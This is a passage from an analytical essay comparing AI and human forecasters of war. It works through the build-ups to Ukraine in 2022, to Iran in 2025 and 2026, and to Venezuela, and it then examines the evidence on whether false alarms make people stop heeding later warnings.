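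Alexander (2026) went further in November, writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. The Metaculus results are better evidence that it equals them than that it beats them. Military planners often ask conditional questions, such as how much a second aircraft carrier in the Gulf would change the odds of a strike, and Alexander reports that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute still rate AI below superforecasters on these.

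It is unclear whether AI will outperform human forecasters. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitics, because so much of the remaining error is unavoidable. Gartzke made a similar argument about war in 1999. The scores so far can't be used to test this prediction, because they would rise toward the human level in the same way whether AI was about to stall there or surpass it.

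### When a weaker forecaster still helps

A model that is less accurate than a prediction market can still be used to improve the market's forecasts. Suppose a market gives a 30% chance of war in each of 20 crises, and six end in war. Its Brier score is 0.21 (lower is better). An overconfident model gives 90% in ten of the crises, five of which end in war, and 10% in the other ten, one of which does. The model scores 0.25. But moving each market forecast 40% of the way towards the model's gives 54% and 22%, and these combined forecasts score 0.178.

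*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) derives how far a forecaster should move from the market's forecast toward the model's. If d is the model's forecast minus the market's, and e is the market's forecast minus the outcome, the best share of the distance to move is the average of −d × e divided by the average of d². In the example, that is 0.08 / 0.20, or 40%. If the model's disagreements with the market are unrelated to the market's errors, the average of d × e is zero and the forecaster should ignore the model.

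They then tested the idea on 4,974 resolved questions, using four openly available language models that could not search the web. Most of the outside forecasts came from markets and crowds, and the rest from statistical models. The best language model's Brier score was 24.94% worse than that of the outside forecasts. A combination with weights learned from earlier questions scored 3.35% better than the outside forecasts, with an uncertainty range of 1.80% to 4.90%.

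The gain was largest where few people were forecasting. The average weight on the models fell from 0.20 in the quietest quarter of markets and crowds to 0.03 in the busiest. The gain was about 5% on Manifold, where people bet play money, but too small to distinguish from zero on Polymarket. A language model would therefore probably add little to the price of a heavily traded contract, such as one on US strikes against Iran, but it might add more to a forecast about a border dispute that few people follow.

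When a model saw the outside forecast first, it added roughly half as much value to the combined forecast. Supplying prices, as ForecastBench does, may therefore raise a system's own score while making it less useful as a second opinion.

These gains need a live test because the language models were answering questions about the past. Tiwari and colleagues did require each model's training data to end at least 31 days before the forecast date. The combination was also better on a later set of 1,173 held-out questions, but the margin could have been due to chance.

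A simpler rule combines yes-or-no judgements. A person and a machine decide separately, and a second person is consulted only if they disagree. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on six sets of past decisions, including 52 questions from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition and 422 from ForecastBench, where the machines were a time-series model and a language model. In all six sets, the rule was more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, but it was less accurate than the machine alone.

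The arithmetic explains both results. If people are right 60% of the time, the machine 70%, and their errors are independent, the rule is right 69.6% of the time and the majority vote 64.8%. The rule beats the machine only when people are nearly as accurate as the machine. If people are right 65% of the time, for example, the rule is right 74.1% of the time. In practice, people and machines tend to make some of the same mistakes, which reduces the gain.

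The rule is also weak at warning of war, because in a quiet country the first person and the machine will nearly always agree that no attack is coming, and the second person will rarely be consulted. Lowering the probability at which the machine's forecast counts as a "yes" would bring in the second person more often, but would also cause more false alarms.

### How few of the questions concern war

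None of these projects has published a comparison of people and machines on conflict questions alone. ForecastBench generates questions from ACLED's data, but the parity announcement gives a single score for all the dataset questions. Metaculus includes geopolitics and nuclear risks among its 17 subject categories but reports its spring results only by question format. The bots did worse than the Pros on yes-or-no questions (−2.51), the format of most questions about attacks, and better on numerical ones (3.47). Metaculus warns against reading much into either figure. A breakdown by subject would be even less reliable, because 99 questions spread evenly over 17 categories would leave about six in each.

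Tiwari and colleagues report a separate score for 72 ACLED questions, but the outside forecast for these came from statistical models that extrapolate past counts, not from people. That forecast scored 0.155, and adding the language models improved the score to 0.149. This gain of about 4% is uncertain because there were so few questions. Questions about ACLED's counts also mostly concern existing violence, not new wars.

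On the 34 geopolitics questions that Li and colleagues scored separately, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.229, although the two differed by only 0.009 across all subjects. This suggests that scores from so few questions may be unreliable. Hatch says that nobody has run a contest between people and machines on geopolitics. Metaculus has come closest, since people and machines both answered some geopolitical questions, but its published results don't show which did better on them.

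## Forecasts compared on the same attacks: Ukraine, Iran and Venezuela

Comparing forecasts of individual attacks can partly fill that gap, because people and machines sometimes record dated forecasts of the same event. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the US attacks on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026, and the US raid on Venezuela in January 2026 all followed build-ups that outsiders could watch. The timing of the forecasts shows how much forecasters learned from the build-ups and how much they still had to guess.

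### Two build-ups near Ukraine

In March and April 2021 Russia massed roughly 100,000 troops near Ukraine and in Crimea. On 22 April its defence minister announced that they would return to their bases, and no invasion followed.

Russian troops began to gather again that autumn. By early December, US intelligence estimated that 70,000 were near the border and Ukrainian officials estimated more than 90,000, according to the background note to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021). A US intelligence report also claimed that Russia had plans to invade with 175,000 troops as soon as early 2022, which Russian diplomats at the United Nations denied.

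Several forecasters were estimating the probability of an invasion. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) lists its users' combined estimate on five dates. Astral Codex Ten's *Ukraine Warcasting* (2022) gives that estimate for other days, along with figures from the play-money market Manifold and the commentator Richard Hanania. Clay Graubard, then a master's student at Oxford who ran a forecasting website, reviewed his own estimates two months after the invasion on a podcast from the careers charity 80,000 Hours (2022). The founder of Insight Prediction, a real-money market, gave its last price in a post quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022).

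| Date | What outsiders could see or hear | Probability of an invasion |
|---|---|---|
| 10–12 December 2021 | 70,000 to 90,000 troops near the border | Metaculus 35% |
| 1 January 2022 | Russia escalating | Graubard 62% |
| 18 January | Talks between Russia and the US | Metaculus 52% |
| 31 January–2 February | Talks failing | Metaculus 44%, then 49%; Hanania 65%; Graubard 88% |
| 12–14 February | US moving its embassy out of Kyiv | Metaculus 65%; Manifold 36%; Graubard above 90% |
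| 18–19 February | President Biden "convinced" that Putin has decided | Metaculus 75% |
| 22–23 February | Russia sending "peacekeepers" into eastern Ukraine | Metaculus 89%; Insight Prediction 78% |

Metaculus describes its forecast as steadily increasing, and the five figures it lists do increase, but the readings that Astral Codex Ten noted fell from 52% to 44% in the second half of January. Graubard also lowered his estimate that month, because Russia and the US were holding serious talks about European security, and raised it when the talks failed. Russia had not withdrawn its troops in the meantime. Diplomacy seems to have moved these forecasts at least as much as satellite images did.

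The gap between forecasters was widest in mid-February. Metaculus' forecast of 65% gives a Brier score of 0.12, and Manifold's 36% gives 0.41. Graubard's score was below 0.01.

Giving extra weight to people with good records did not help Metaculus in this case. *900 Forecasters on Whether Russia Will Invade Ukraine* (2022) reports that around 18 February the plain median of more than 900 forecasters put the chance of an invasion at 79%, while the site's weighted forecast was 65%. This may be because people with good records have learned to stay close to base rates, which makes them more accurate on most questions but less accurate when something unusual happens.

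Good Judgment's superforecasters changed their estimates more sharply with the news than the other groups did. Astral Codex Ten thought Metaculus did better than them, but couldn't tell whether this reflected skill or the wording of the questions, which differed a lot. The question on RAND's site required at least 50,000 Russian troops to enter Ukraine, including the separatist-held east, by the end of 2022. Good Judgment Open's *Between 30 December 2021 and 31 May 2022, will NATO and/or a* (2021) asked whether NATO or a member state would accuse Russia of invading.

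Final probabilities on crowd-forecasting sites are poor evidence of foresight. Good Judgment Open's final crowd forecast gave the right answer 100%, but the question stayed open until the invasion began. RAND's crowd finished at 89%, and a reader needs the daily chart to see when it reached that level.

### What the experts expected

Expert surveys give different impressions depending on the question. In *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report*, Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues (2022) polled American scholars of international relations between 16 December and 31 January. Of the 378 who answered, 56% said Russia would use military force within a year against Ukrainian forces, or in parts of Ukraine where it was not already operating. Another 20% said it would not, and 24% did not know.

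Marginal Revolution's *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine* points out that the question did not mention a full-scale invasion. A limited operation in the east, like those many people were predicting, would have made the 56% right.

*Utility-based predictions of military escalation* (Driedger and Polianskii, 2023) surveyed English-language forecasts, and a few Russian ones, from late 2021 up to the invasion of Ukraine. Most experts thought a full-scale invasion unlikely because the casualties, sanctions and isolation would hurt Russia so badly. Driedger and Polianskii had thought the same. Their survey covered the most prominent accounts, not a random sample, so "most" applies to the experts governments and journalists were likely to hear.

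The general public did not obviously do worse. In YouGov's *Daily Survey* (2022), conducted on 24–26 January, 62% of a thousand American adults thought Russia was very or fairly likely to invade Ukraine within two years. But 21% thought the same of Poland, a NATO member, which suggests that some of the 62% were expressing a general fear of Russia.

### Why the same images supported opposite forecasts

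Everyone in the table could see the same satellite pictures. Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster, told 80,000 Hours that his first answer in January had been "I don't think it makes sense. So probably not." He called this mirror imaging, the assumption that an opponent sees a situation as the analyst does. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, had been agnostic because a bluff has to look like a real threat to work.

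A numerical example illustrates Wiblin's point. Suppose an analyst considers a bluff and an attack equally likely. If a bluffing government is as likely to mass 100,000 troops as an attacking one, seeing the troops does not change the odds. Less visible preparations are more informative if a bluffer is likely to skip them. If an attacker moves blood supplies to the front nine times in ten and a bluffer three times in ten, seeing the supplies move raises the chance of attack from 50% to 75% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3)).

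De Neufville changed his mind in February after reports of blood supplies and new rules for conscripts, though he still thought a thorough bluffer might do all of that.

Forecasts also depended on how hard people expected the war to be for Russia. The strategist Edward Luttwak correctly judged from the number of troops that Russia would struggle to conquer Ukraine, but he wrongly concluded that Putin, being no fool, would not try. Hanania thought Ukraine might collapse as fast as the Afghan government had in 2021, and he gave the invasion higher odds than most people did. He was right about the invasion but wrong about the fighting.

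An analyst who knew what the war would cost Russia would therefore have made a worse forecast than one who shared the Kremlin's illusions. Driedger and Polianskii find that the experts estimated the costs soundly but missed that Russian leaders had grown more willing to take risks and were too sure that the war would go well. Satellites could not photograph either of these. Both are the kind of private information that Fearon described, although in this case the Russian government was itself misinformed.

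Graubard credited his forecast to a theory of what each side wanted, which he used to decide which events to look for. By the end he was spending eight or nine hours a day on the question. Moving from 96% to 99% took several days and improved his Brier score by 0.0015. De Neufville thought that anyone so sure was leaving too little room for things nobody had thought of.

The traffic jam that Jeffrey Lewis spotted near Belgorod came last, at about 3:30 a.m. on the 24th. Metaculus was already near 90% by then, so the jam added little evidence about whether Russia would invade, but it indicated the hour of the invasion, which none of the probabilities did.

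### Iran in June 2025

The US attack on Iran on 21 June 2025 shows how a government's statements can mislead forecasters about when an attack will happen. Israel had begun bombing Iran on 13 June, and two days later at least 28 US tanker aircraft headed east across the Atlantic. On 19 June the White House said that President Trump would decide within two weeks whether to join the attack. US bombers took off about a day and a half later.

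A forecaster who took the statement at face value and spread the chance of an attack evenly over the fourteen days would have given at most a 14% chance to the two days in which it came. The tankers were evidence for a higher probability.

### Iran in February 2026

The build-up of early 2026 was larger and slower. On 10 February, *Anticipating Possible US Strikes on Iran* (2026), a note from the humanitarian analysis group ACAPS, reported that the US had been moving more offensive and defensive forces into the region than during the June 2025 war. It described the conditions for an attack and the threats on both sides but gave no probability.

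Three other sources did give numbers. VICO, a company that sells AI forecasts based on news and expert judgements, published its own record in *Notes on Iran* (2026). Persian Popoff's *US Strikes Iran By...?* (2026), an unofficial tracking site, copied Polymarket's prices. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, asked five language models for probabilities based on the news up to 27 February.

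| Date | What outsiders could see or hear | Probability of a US strike |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Build-up under way | VICO 40%, within a month |
| 12 February | More US forces than in June 2025; first talks held in Muscat | VICO 76%, by 31 March |
| 19 February | Trump gives Iran 10 to 15 days | VICO 89%, Polymarket 63.5%, by 31 March |
| 22 February | Second aircraft carrier deploying | Polymarket 20%, by 28 February |
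| 25 February | More talks about to start in Geneva | Polymarket 10% by 28 February, 61% by 31 March |
| 27 February | Mediators report progress | Five language models 75–90%, no deadline |

The US and Israel struck on the morning of 28 February.

On 25 February, Polymarket traders put the chance of a US strike at 10% by 28 February, 47% by 15 March, 61% by 31 March and 69% by 30 June. They placed 37 percentage points, more than half of the total, on the first half of March. That was a reasonable reading of Trump's deadline, which would run out between 1 and 6 March. But the strike came by 28 February, so the 10% forecast had a Brier score of 0.81. The price of that contract had halved in three days as the Geneva talks approached.

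An Israeli defence official told Reuters that planners had set the date weeks earlier, The Jerusalem Post reports. Traders could not see that timetable, but they had reason to react to the talks, which could still have led Trump to cancel, as he had in January.

### VICO's 89%

VICO presents the US strike as its key forecast and compares its 19 February forecast with Polymarket's price that day. VICO's Brier score for that day is (0.89 − 1)² = 0.012, and Polymarket's is (0.635 − 1)² = 0.133, which is eleven times as high (lower is better).

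This is very weak evidence that VICO's forecast was better than the market's. VICO gave the strike a probability of 89%, which is 1.4 times the market's 63.5% (0.89 / 0.635). Someone who began with no opinion about which probability was right should now favour VICO's by 58% to 42%. Reaching 95% would take nine independent results like this in a row. With the same forecasts, a single crisis that ended without a strike would cancel more than three of those results, because the market would have given that outcome 3.3 times the probability VICO did (0.365 / 0.11).

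VICO also chose which result to publicise. If twenty companies had each published odds on Iran, several would have given higher odds than Polymarket on 19 February even if none of them had skill, and only those companies would have had a reason to write about it in March. VICO's public series on Iran began on 20 January, a few days after Trump backed away from the strike that his own advisers expected, so its record does not include the crisis that would have tested whether it raises false alarms.

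The 89% may also partly reflect a human estimate. Li and colleagues print one answer that quotes news reports of 18 February in which a source put the chance of "kinetic action" at 90%. A system that turns news into probabilities would have had good reason to give a similar figure the next day. Using such a report is sensible forecasting, but it does not show that the software detected something people had missed.

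Accounts of Polymarket's odds also differ. VICO says they did not return above 50% until 27 February, while Persian Popoff puts them at 61% on 25 February for the same deadline of 31 March. The contract for 15 March stood at 47% that day, so VICO may have been following a different contract. Both accounts are second-hand, and one comes from a competitor, so Polymarket's own price history would be a better source.

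VICO's other successes are less convincing. It reports giving a 99% chance to the removal of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, compared with a widely reported 68% on the prediction market Kalshi, but the 99% is from 1 March, after the strikes had killed him. Before the last week of February, VICO's forecast was a little over 50%.

On the same day, VICO's model gave a 98.5% probability that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, while Polymarket was at 35%. VICO suggests that traders were stuck arguing about what counts as a closure, while its model treated a halt in practice as enough. The two figures are probabilities of different events, so the gap between them doesn't show that either is wrong.

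VICO says its models score below 0.15 on past data and offers the details to customers. If one in ten of the events happened, forecasting 10% every time would score 0.09, which is better.

A later press account exaggerated how far ahead VICO had forecast the attack. In *Hány menekült jön, hol lesz háború?*, a July article for the Hungarian weekly HVG, Bedő (2026) wrote that VICO had foreseen it almost exactly, a month and a half ahead. The dates in the same paragraph, 19 and 28 February, are nine days apart. The month and a half is roughly the time the forecast had left to run.

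VICO did publish some forecasts before the outcomes were known. On 1 March it gave the clerical government a 67% chance of keeping control for another 90 days, and the Revolutionary Guards a 23% chance of overthrowing it. A few hundred such forecasts, all kept on the record, would be better evidence of its accuracy than its call on Iran.

### Four chatbots and a date

On 25 February The Jerusalem Post published a test in which it pressed four chatbots to name the day of a US strike. Claude at first gave no date, replying that any specific day would be invented, but after more prompting gave 7 or 8 March. Gemini gave a window from the evening of 4 March to the evening of 6 March. ChatGPT gave 1 March, then 3 March. Grok gave 28 February and repeated that date when asked again.

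The test did take place before the strikes. The OECD's incident database has an entry for it, *AI Models Pressured to Predict US Strike Date on Iran*, dated the day the article appeared. After the strikes, Grok's answer spread quickly on X, which belongs to the same group as Grok's maker, xAI.

Luck is enough to explain a chatbot's success. If a strike was certain to come within the next 15 days and equally likely on each day, four different guesses would include the right day 27% of the time (4 / 15). The chatbots named eight different days, counting Gemini's window, Claude's weekend and both of ChatGPT's dates, so at least one of them would have been able to claim success 53% of the time (8 / 15).

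Public clues had also narrowed the choice of dates. *xAI's Grok accurately predicts Feb 28 US-Israel strikes on Iran* (Çıtak, 2026) mentions the Geneva talks and Trump's deadline. Grok had described "a limited US strike", but the attack was a joint US-Israeli campaign that killed Iran's leader on its first day. It would be interesting if Grok named the right day in several future crises.

### Language models reading the news of the war

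*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* is a more careful test of what language models could have foreseen. Li and colleagues chose eleven moments between 27 February and 6 March and wrote 42 questions about what might happen next. For each moment, they gave five models the news from twelve outlets up to that point. This news grew from 158 articles to 1,787 and was cut to a fixed length. The models had no search tool and answered each question once.

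Only the first moment, 27 February, is relevant to the onset of the war. The paper reports scores, from which the probabilities can be calculated.

| Model | US strikes on Iran likely? | Could the US put sanctions or diplomacy first? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 36% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85% | 41% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 80% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75% | 65% |

All five gave strikes a high probability, averaging 81%. Polymarket's probability two days earlier was 61%, but the five were answering a question with no deadline, so a strike in the summer would also have counted.

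The second column makes the first less impressive, because three of the models rated it likely both that the US would strike and that it would choose diplomacy over military action. The loose wording ("could") partly excuses this contradiction. But when the researchers asked, on the same news, how the crisis would most probably end, every model described a fairly quick settlement, with the build-up as a means of pressure. A planner who asked only one of these questions would have expected either war or a deal, depending on the question.

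Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the more consistent pair of answers. Its reasoning was that such a large deployment creates its own political pressure, because Trump could not withdraw the forces without losing credibility. One of its later answers mentions more than a hundred refuelling tankers. The models had no movement data of their own, but they drew on reporting by journalists who did.

Some later news also reached the models, although Li and colleagues picked a war that began after the models were trained and gave them only articles published before the moment of each forecast. In an answer set in the first hours of 28 February, before Iran had responded, Claude wrote that Iran had already fired missiles at US bases and that Khamenei's son had succeeded him. The paper's timeline puts the succession on 3 March. News sites often update a story under its original date, which may explain the leak.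 That answer gave Iranian retaliation a 95% chance, the highest of the five.

It is unclear whether the same thing affected the answers for 27 February, so the 81% is best treated as an upper estimate of what the models could have foreseen. The choice of moments has a similar flaw, because the researchers picked them knowing that each had turned out to matter. One of the questions for 27 February already uses the name of the US operation that began the next day.

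Across all 42 questions, the models' probabilities were on average 28 points away from what had happened by mid-March, compared with 50 points for always answering 50%. They did best on economic effects such as gas prices, and worse on what governments would decide. On average, the five models gave an 82% chance that Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments, which it had not done. A model that tends to predict escalation will appear skilled whenever a crisis escalates, so forecasts of one war cannot show whether a model has skill or only that tendency.

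### Venezuela in January 2026

The gap between seeing the force and knowing the date of the attack was widest in Venezuela. The largest US warships were visible for about seven weeks before troops captured Nicolás Maduro on 3 January.

Even someone who had seen the full plans in mid-December would not have known the day of the attack. They might have forecast Christmas Day, which planners considered before postponing, and been nine days early.

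Traders doubted that the raid would happen at all, according to prosecutors in the insider-trading case over it. A low price may have been fair even though the raid happened, because the ships had other missions and could have spent the year on those without a landing.

### The build-ups that came to nothing

In all of these cases the build-up was public at least six days before the attack, and in three of them for weeks. Estimates of whether an attack would come varied much more in quality, and were better for Ukraine than for Venezuela. Apart from Grok, hardly anyone outside government correctly predicted the date. Movement data were useful at the start, when they showed that an attack had become possible, and again in the last hours. In between, the forecasters who did well were mostly following diplomacy and thinking about one leader's intentions.

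These cases were chosen because they ended in attacks, though, which favors a forecaster who always expects war. The effect is clear when we add two build-ups from the same years that ended without an attack, near Ukraine in spring 2021 and around Iran in mid-January 2026. The table gives the average Brier score of three people who never change their forecast.

| Build-ups counted | Always says 90% | Always says 65% | Always says 50% |
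|---|---|---|---|
| The four that ended in an attack | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Those four and the two that did not | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On the four attacks, a forecaster who always says 90% scores twelve times better than one who always says 65%, which is close to the gap between VICO and Polymarket. If just two cases without an attack are added, the 90% forecaster scores worse than someone who knows nothing and always says 50%.

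Six cases are still far too few, and the two in which no attack followed are both famous, one because of what Russia did the following year and the other because officials told reporters how close an attack had come. The comparison would also have to include exercises and shows of force that led to nothing and that nobody wrote about.

The scholars' poll of winter 2021–22 is a small example of how to test forecasters. Hendrix and colleagues put the question about Ukraine to half of their sample and asked the other half whether China would use force against Taiwan within a year. Of those asked about Ukraine, 56% said yes, compared with 11% of those asked about Taiwan. Because the researchers asked both questions before the outcomes were known, the poll shows that these experts could tell a crisis that led to war from one that did not. A survey about Ukraine alone could not have shown this.

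## False alarms and whether people stop heeding warnings

People who receive warnings of wars that don't happen may start to ignore later warnings. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. If the effect is strong, a system that catches more attacks by allowing more false alarms could leave a country worse prepared than one that rarely warns. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory studies and tornado warnings, and it is mixed.

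### Alarms in the laboratory

In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described the best-known early experiments. He told volunteers that they were about to receive a painful electric shock, cancelled it, and later gave them the same warning again. Bodily signs of fear, such as a raised heart rate, were weaker after the second warning, so a single false alarm can blunt fear. This is weaker evidence about behaviour, because the volunteers mostly had only to wait, and a planner can decide to move aircraft without being afraid.

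In a 1995 experiment, James Bliss and colleagues interrupted volunteers doing a demanding task with alarms. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were genuine. About nine in ten volunteers matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so people whose alarms were genuine a quarter of the time answered roughly a quarter of them. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) cites this work as evidence that people respond in proportion to how likely they think the danger is.

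Matching, or answering alarms at the rate they prove genuine, is a poor rule for people who cannot tell which alarms are genuine. Suppose that answering an alarm means a loss of 1 unit, ignoring a genuine one means a loss of 50, and one alarm in four is genuine. Someone who answers every alarm loses 1 unit per alarm. Someone who answers a quarter of them at random loses about 9.6 per alarm on average.

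LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, varied the rate of false alarms in a game where students decided each night whether to salt icy roads. Salting cost $1,000, while not salting risked a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. A decision aid recommended whether to salt. The researchers made it more or less cautious, so that between 53% and 68% of its recommendations to salt were false alarms.

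The students' trust in the forecasts rose from 2.33 to 2.76 on a six-point scale as false alarms fell, but they followed the advice most closely in the two middle groups and least closely in the group with the fewest false alarms. That group's aid failed to warn of 11 of the 18 frosts, and these misses probably made the students less willing to follow its advice.

### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings resemble warnings of war in that the event is rare and deadly, and usually does not follow the warning. The US National Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the named area during the stated period, and about three in four warnings are false by that measure.

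The strongest evidence for a cry-wolf effect comes from casualty data. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings that proved false. With other factors held constant, a ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. These are large differences, but the study did not measure whether people took shelter, and places with many false alarms may differ from other places in ways it did not control for.

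Two studies compared people's own accounts of what they had done with the actual false-alarm ratio in their county. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed people within a month of a severe storm. Lim and colleagues surveyed residents of twelve southeastern states online in the summer of 2016.

| | Trainor and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
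|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | About 800, across the US | 4,162, in the Southeast |
| Actual false-alarm ratio | Above 50% in most areas | 87% to 88% on average |
| What people believed | 65% rated false alarms 1 or 2 out of 10 for frequency | 39% of warnings false, on average |
| Change in the odds of taking action for each ten-point rise in the actual ratio | 7% to 28% lower | Between 3% lower and 15% higher |

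The last row gives approximate 95% ranges calculated from the published results, using the first pair of Lim and colleagues' four surveys. The ranges do not overlap, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The Southeast may be different. About 30% of respondents there lived in counties where every warning over five years had been false, and once nearly all warnings are false, a few more may make no difference. People may also have remembered their actions less accurately in the online surveys.

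People in both studies had little idea how often warnings failed. Trainor and colleagues found that the actual false alarm ratio predicted whether people took action, but the ratio people perceived did not. The cry-wolf explanation assumes that people notice false alarms. If they respond less without noticing, either they learn from false alarms unconsciously or something else about counties with more false alarms explains their behaviour. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about their finding.

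Earlier research on hurricanes and floods mostly found no cry-wolf effect, according to their review. People may also forgive false alarms about the weather easily. Lim and colleagues' respondents reported much more relief and gratitude than anger after a false alarm. Of those surveyed, 58% agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen next time, but 44% said it would make them more critical. These answers were about hypothetical warnings, so they are weak evidence of what people would do.

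US forecasters now use a higher threshold for issuing tornado warnings, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. This means fewer false alarms, but also more missed tornadoes and less time to take cover. Simmons and Sutter's estimates imply that this trade would not reduce casualties, because the harm from shorter notice roughly cancels the benefit of fewer false alarms. Reducing false alarms while also giving longer notice requires better forecasting.

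### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

The best wartime evidence comes from phone data rather than surveys. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) tracked about 17 million mobile devices, or 60% of the connected population, and compared their movement in the minutes before and after more than 3,000 air-raid alerts between March and September 2022. Movement rose sharply when an alert sounded, but the increase became much smaller as the war went on.

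Van Dijcke and colleagues tested whether responses to alerts had weakened for reasons other than people ignoring them. If people had learned to go straight to a basement, their phones would still have shown drops in altitude, but those drops faded too. If people had started sheltering indoors behind two walls, the decline should have been smaller among those away from home, but it was almost identical. The quality of the alerts did not explain the decline either, because responses weakened even where alerts were more reliable. The decline was fastest where people had recently spent the most time under alarm.

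People with alert fatigue are tired of alarms and may ignore even accurate ones. This differs from the cry-wolf effect, in which people stop responding because earlier warnings were wrong. The difference matters for design because better accuracy would restore trust but might do little to reduce fatigue.

Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that responses to the alerts prevented 35% to 45% of potential civilian casualties, even though people gradually responded less. They also estimate that steady responses would have prevented another 8% to 15% of the casualties that occurred later. These estimates are much less certain than the movement data because they depend on a statistical link between movement and casualties.

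### From weather to war

Tornado warnings and air-raid alerts disrupt people's lives for minutes or hours. Mobilising an army takes thousands of people from their jobs and may alarm the other side, so each false alarm does far more harm and gives officials stronger reasons to resist acting on the next one. Officials also learn less from each alarm, because it may take years to discover whether an attack that never came had been planned, whereas people know within the hour whether a tornado warning was right.

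In Trainor and colleagues' survey, over 80% of people understood a false alarm as a predicted event that did not happen, and more than three-quarters of those volunteered an opinion about whether the warning had been justified. The same distinction between whether an event happened and whether the warning was justified applies to spring 2021, when Russia massed troops near Ukraine but did not invade.

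Unlike storms, armies can also cause false alarms deliberately. A government can hold large exercises every year until its neighbours treat troop movements as routine, then attack under cover of an exercise.

Warnings of war differ in that they go first to a small group of professionals. This should help governments, because those professionals could learn the true false-alarm rate if someone recorded it.

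### Israel in 1973 and 2023

In the spring of 1973, Israeli intelligence received reports that Egypt would attack in May. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, raised the army's readiness and called up some reservists at considerable expense. No attack came. When Egyptian and Syrian forces massed that autumn, Zeira again thought war unlikely, and his judgement carried more authority because he had been right in May. Israel began large-scale mobilisation only on the morning of 6 October, a few hours before the attack.

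The May alarm probably contributed to the failure, but it is hard to say how much. Israeli intelligence also believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had the aircraft and missiles to strike deep inside Israel. That belief might have produced the same low estimate of the risk of war in October even without the May mobilisation. Egypt also presented its October build-up as an exercise, as it had with earlier ones.

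One false alarm justifies only a modest loss of trust. Suppose an official has no idea how reliable a source's warnings are and considers every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. The official should give the first warning a 50% chance of being right. After one false alarm, the chance that the next warning is right falls to about 33%, and after ten in a row to about 8%, which is still well above the 2% at which dispersing aircraft was worthwhile in the earlier example. An official could therefore reasonably have trusted the October warnings less than those in May and still taken inexpensive precautions.

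Fifty years later, Hamas attacked from Gaza, one of the most heavily monitored territories in the world, and killed at least 1,195 people. Israel's security service, the Shin Bet, had a particularly good indicator that night because, according to Israel Hayom's *The signs were there* (2024), it had planted Israeli SIM cards that Hamas's elite fighters used and could see when the cards were switched on.

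| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From the evening of 5 October | Hamas gradually activates 45 SIM cards |
| About 3:00 a.m., 7 October | The head of Israel's Southern Command hears that the elite fighters have not disappeared |
| 3:03 a.m. | The Shin Bet alerts other agencies to possible "Hamas offensive activity" |
| 4:30 a.m. | The Shin Bet's chief briefs his deputies, and a small team goes south |
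| About 6:30 a.m. | The attack begins |

Most of these times come from Michigan Public (2025), which summarises the Shin Bet's inquiry. *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (Ilnai, 2024) is the source for the 3:00 a.m. message. Early press reports said 1,000 cards had come on at once, but the army and the Shin Bet told The Jerusalem Post that only dozens had, as in previous incidents.

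The Shin Bet's agents discounted the SIM cards because Hamas had activated a similar number of them at the same time a year earlier. Officials were working on the assumption that night that Hamas was holding a drill, as it had before. Military investigators found at least five warning signs, including suspicious rocket movements, according to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. Intelligence officers had found a plausible explanation for each, mostly that something similar had happened before.

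Pattern-of-life analysis is seriously vulnerable to rehearsals because they enter the record of normal activity. The better an attacker rehearses, the more normal the attack looks. An activation a year earlier that was not followed by an attack was also far too little evidence that the sign was harmless.

The officers may have been right that an attack was unlikely. If similar signs had appeared on many earlier nights, each was a weak indicator. Investigators who know the outcome will also always find signs. The officers' response is easier to criticize. At 3:03 a.m. Israel had more than three hours to wake garrisons and move troops closer to the fence, which would have caused little disruption if the activity had been a drill.

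Habituation was only part of the failure, since some people still believed the signs. Junior analysts and border sentries had raised the alarm before the attack, according to a study by IDA, a US defence research institute. A review in CTC Sentinel (2024) attributes the failure to an accumulation of problems among both politicians and intelligence officers.

### RYaN and the five missiles

Officials can also believe a false alarm. In 1981 the Soviet Union began RYaN (from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack"), one of the largest attempts to forecast an attack from activity indicators. Moscow told its intelligence officers abroad to watch for lights burning late in ministries, unusual numbers of parked cars and blood drives.

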